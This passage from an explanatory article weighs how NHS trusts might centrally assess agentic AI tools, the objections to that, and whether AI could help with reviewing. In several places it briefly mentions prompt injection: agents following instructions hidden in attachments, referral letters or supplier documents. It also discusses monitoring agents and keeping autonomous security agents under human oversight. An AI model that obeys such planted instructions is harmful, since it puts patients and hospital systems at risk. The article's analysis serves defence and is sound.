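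The badge is meant to cover "safety, accuracy, and alignment", but security is not listed. An agent could be accurate and well behaved in a test and still follow instructions hidden in an attachment. The score might cover such attacks under safety, but a buyer should check before treating the badge as a security review.

Founders of six health technology companies are helping to design TrustX, including the founder of TORTUS, which makes an AI scribe. Digital Health's *Initiative launched for the safe use of agentic AI* (2025) quotes their joint promise to "set a benchmark for responsible innovation". They know how agents fail in practice, so a test designed without them might be unrealistic. But they have an interest in a test that their products can pass, so someone with no product to sell should set the pass mark. All these descriptions come from the launch, when TrustX had plans but no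 results. Trusts are not required to use it.

### What Roy-Highley and colleagues propose

Roy-Highley and colleagues, who found safety documents missing for 70% of NHS tools, recommend "centralised assessment with local risk management", BMJ Group reports. A national body would assess each product, and each trust would then manage the risks of using it on its own wards. They also want a way for trusts to share good practice and lists of the hazards that usually arise when a hospital installs a given kind of software.

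The second proposal is to have the Care Quality Commission enforce the clinical safety standards. Trusts would also answer for their compliance under the NHS Oversight Framework, which national officials use to judge their performance. This would give a chief executive a reason to protect the safety officer's time. But the commission would need to hire people who can judge the quality of a safety case. Otherwise it may only count documents, which would give trusts a new reason to produce documents that nobody reads.

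The third proposal is a proper career path for clinical safety officers, with tiers of competence like those in other industries where mistakes can kill. A junior officer could handle a simple program, while a senior one, perhaps shared between several trusts, handled AI agents. This would cost money. Trusts have an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent officers, so adding one at each of the 205 trusts would increase the time available by about three-quarters.

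The proposals fit together, because a central assessment is of little use to a trust with no officer to apply it. However, they rest on a study of clinical safety, which acknowledges that written survey comments lack the depth of interviews. A trust would need security staff as well as clinicians to check an agent's permissions. The study also notes an opposing pressure, because the NHS must raise its productivity by 2% every year. A manager can meet that target sooner by launching a tool than by reviewing it.

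Parts of this plan are not new. In NHS England's *Digital clinical safety strategy* (2021), national bodies promised a single source of safety information for the whole service, with "best practice blueprints". Five years later, trust staff were still complaining that each organisation had to solve the same problems from scratch.

### Objections to central assurance

A national review could make hospitals less careful. People already describe the scribe registry's suppliers as approved, although NHS England leaves the assurance to each buyer. To make its result harder to misread, a national team could publish the settings it tested and the checks it left out, and let a trust use the agent only after the trust had confirmed its own settings. A busy trust could confirm them without looking, so somebody would have to inspect a sample. If inspectors spent five hours at each of 20 trusts a year,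 they would add only 100 hours to the 3,300 hours.

The risk that one error reaches every trust is harder to remove. It would help if ten trusts used the agent for three months before the rest. Some of those ten could also carry out the full 60-hour review to independently check the national team's work. If five did so, they would add 225 hours of work. Central review would save staff time but still leave some of this risk, which is a reason to keep the ability to switch the agent off everywhere at once.

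Suppliers and doctors may object that a central team would be slow. At 300 hours for each product, a team of five could review about 26 a year. If companies submitted 50 a year, the queue would grow by 24 each year, and staff tired of waiting would find their own tools. The team could spend less time on agents that only read public documents and more on those that write to patient records. It would also have to publish its waiting times, because a trust can plan around a six-month wait it knows about. Separate local reviews are not necessarily faster, as the late chest-scan launches showed.

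Another worry is that trust staff who never review products may become unable to question a supplier or tell when a national assessment doesn't fit their hospital. The National Programme for IT suffered because central decisions took too little account of differences between hospitals. Seconding trust staff to the central team for a few months at a time would keep some reviewing skill in hospitals and give the team people who know how an outpatient department works. However, the trusts that can spare someone will mostly be the better-staffed ones.

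The hardest objection to answer is that national bodies are losing staff too. In March 2025 the government announced that it would abolish NHS England, merge its work into the Department of Health and Social Care and cut the two bodies' combined workforce by about half. Earlier reorganisations had already split up the people who worked on digital safety. According to a note added to the 2021 strategy, one of its teams moved into NHS England's general patient safety team, and another is now primarily responsible for the safety of NHS England's own programmes. ICBs, the obvious place to pool work regionally, are also making redundancies.

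Trusts could pay for central review themselves. Split among 200 trusts, 300 hours of review comes to an hour and a half each, and each trust would save 45 hours. But somebody first has to collect the money and employ the reviewers, then keep them in post for when the agent changes. If the government cuts the central team after trusts have come to rely on it, the trusts will no longer have the staff to do the work themselves.

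### Whether AI could do some of the reviewing

AI might ease the shortage of reviewers, since it is well suited to some of their work. An AI tool could read a supplier's documents and list the functions they do not cover. It could compare two versions of a safety case, or send a referral agent thousands of letters with hidden instructions to see which instructions it follows. It could also monitor logs. Agents can act faster than people can review their actions, according to CyberMaterial's summary of the joint guidance from the five countries' cyber agencies, so some automatic monitoring is probably unavoidable for a busy agent.

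Government experts support using AI for cyber defence, within limits. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces advice on using AI to strengthen systems and detect threats, which the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, worked on with the NCSC. In September 2026 the NCSC's Dave Chismon began *One does not simply defend agentically* with a trade saying that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' problems are political. He wrote that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers, but can still do a great deal with it.

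Hospitals have many security problems that faster detection alone would not solve. An AI tool may find within seconds that a ward's system needs an update, but the ward still has to agree to a time when it can do without the system. Faster detection would not have been enough for Ireland's HSE either, because it did not investigate the warnings it already had.

Cyber Shield may eventually give hospitals agents of this kind. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* describes "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against attacks. They would work together nationally but stay under the control of individual organisations. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages agents that can act without a person intervening. Local control is sensible because a national agent might disconnect a server without having the information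 that an intensive care unit was using it. However, each hospital would then need someone able to decide what the agent may disconnect.

A reviewing agent also needs scrutiny. To check another agent's permissions, it needs access to accounts and settings across the hospital, which makes it valuable to an attacker. A dishonest supplier could hide instructions in the documents the reviewing agent reads. If both agents use the same underlying model, they may also miss the same problems. DIGIT reports that the NCSC recommends human oversight and technically enforced controls for higher-risk uses, and a reviewer with that much access would be one. Giving it read-only access to settings would remove much of the danger.

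A central team could handle these problems better than 200 trusts could. If AI halved the national review to 150 hours, the total in the example would fall only from 3,300 hours to 3,150. A tool that helped each trust's IT staff inspect their own accounts would save more. If it cut the work at each trust from 15 hours to ten, the total would fall to 2,300. AI can also free those staff for other work. Rotherham, a trust in South Yorkshire, cut calls to its IT help desk by 28% after it introduced an AI agent, according to Digital Health, though this helps security only if the trust spends the saved time on it.

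Finding weaknesses is also less than half of the job. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned that AI could cause an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months by letting attackers find old weaknesses on a huge scale. NCSC's *Cyber chief* blames years of "tech on the cheap" and calls for urgent investment. The NCSC has an interest in more spending on security, but O'Sullivan gives an example that supports its argument. Ransomware crippled the council for Scotland's Western Isles in November 2023, and auditors later found that the council had known about many of the weaknesses since 2021–22 but never fixed them.
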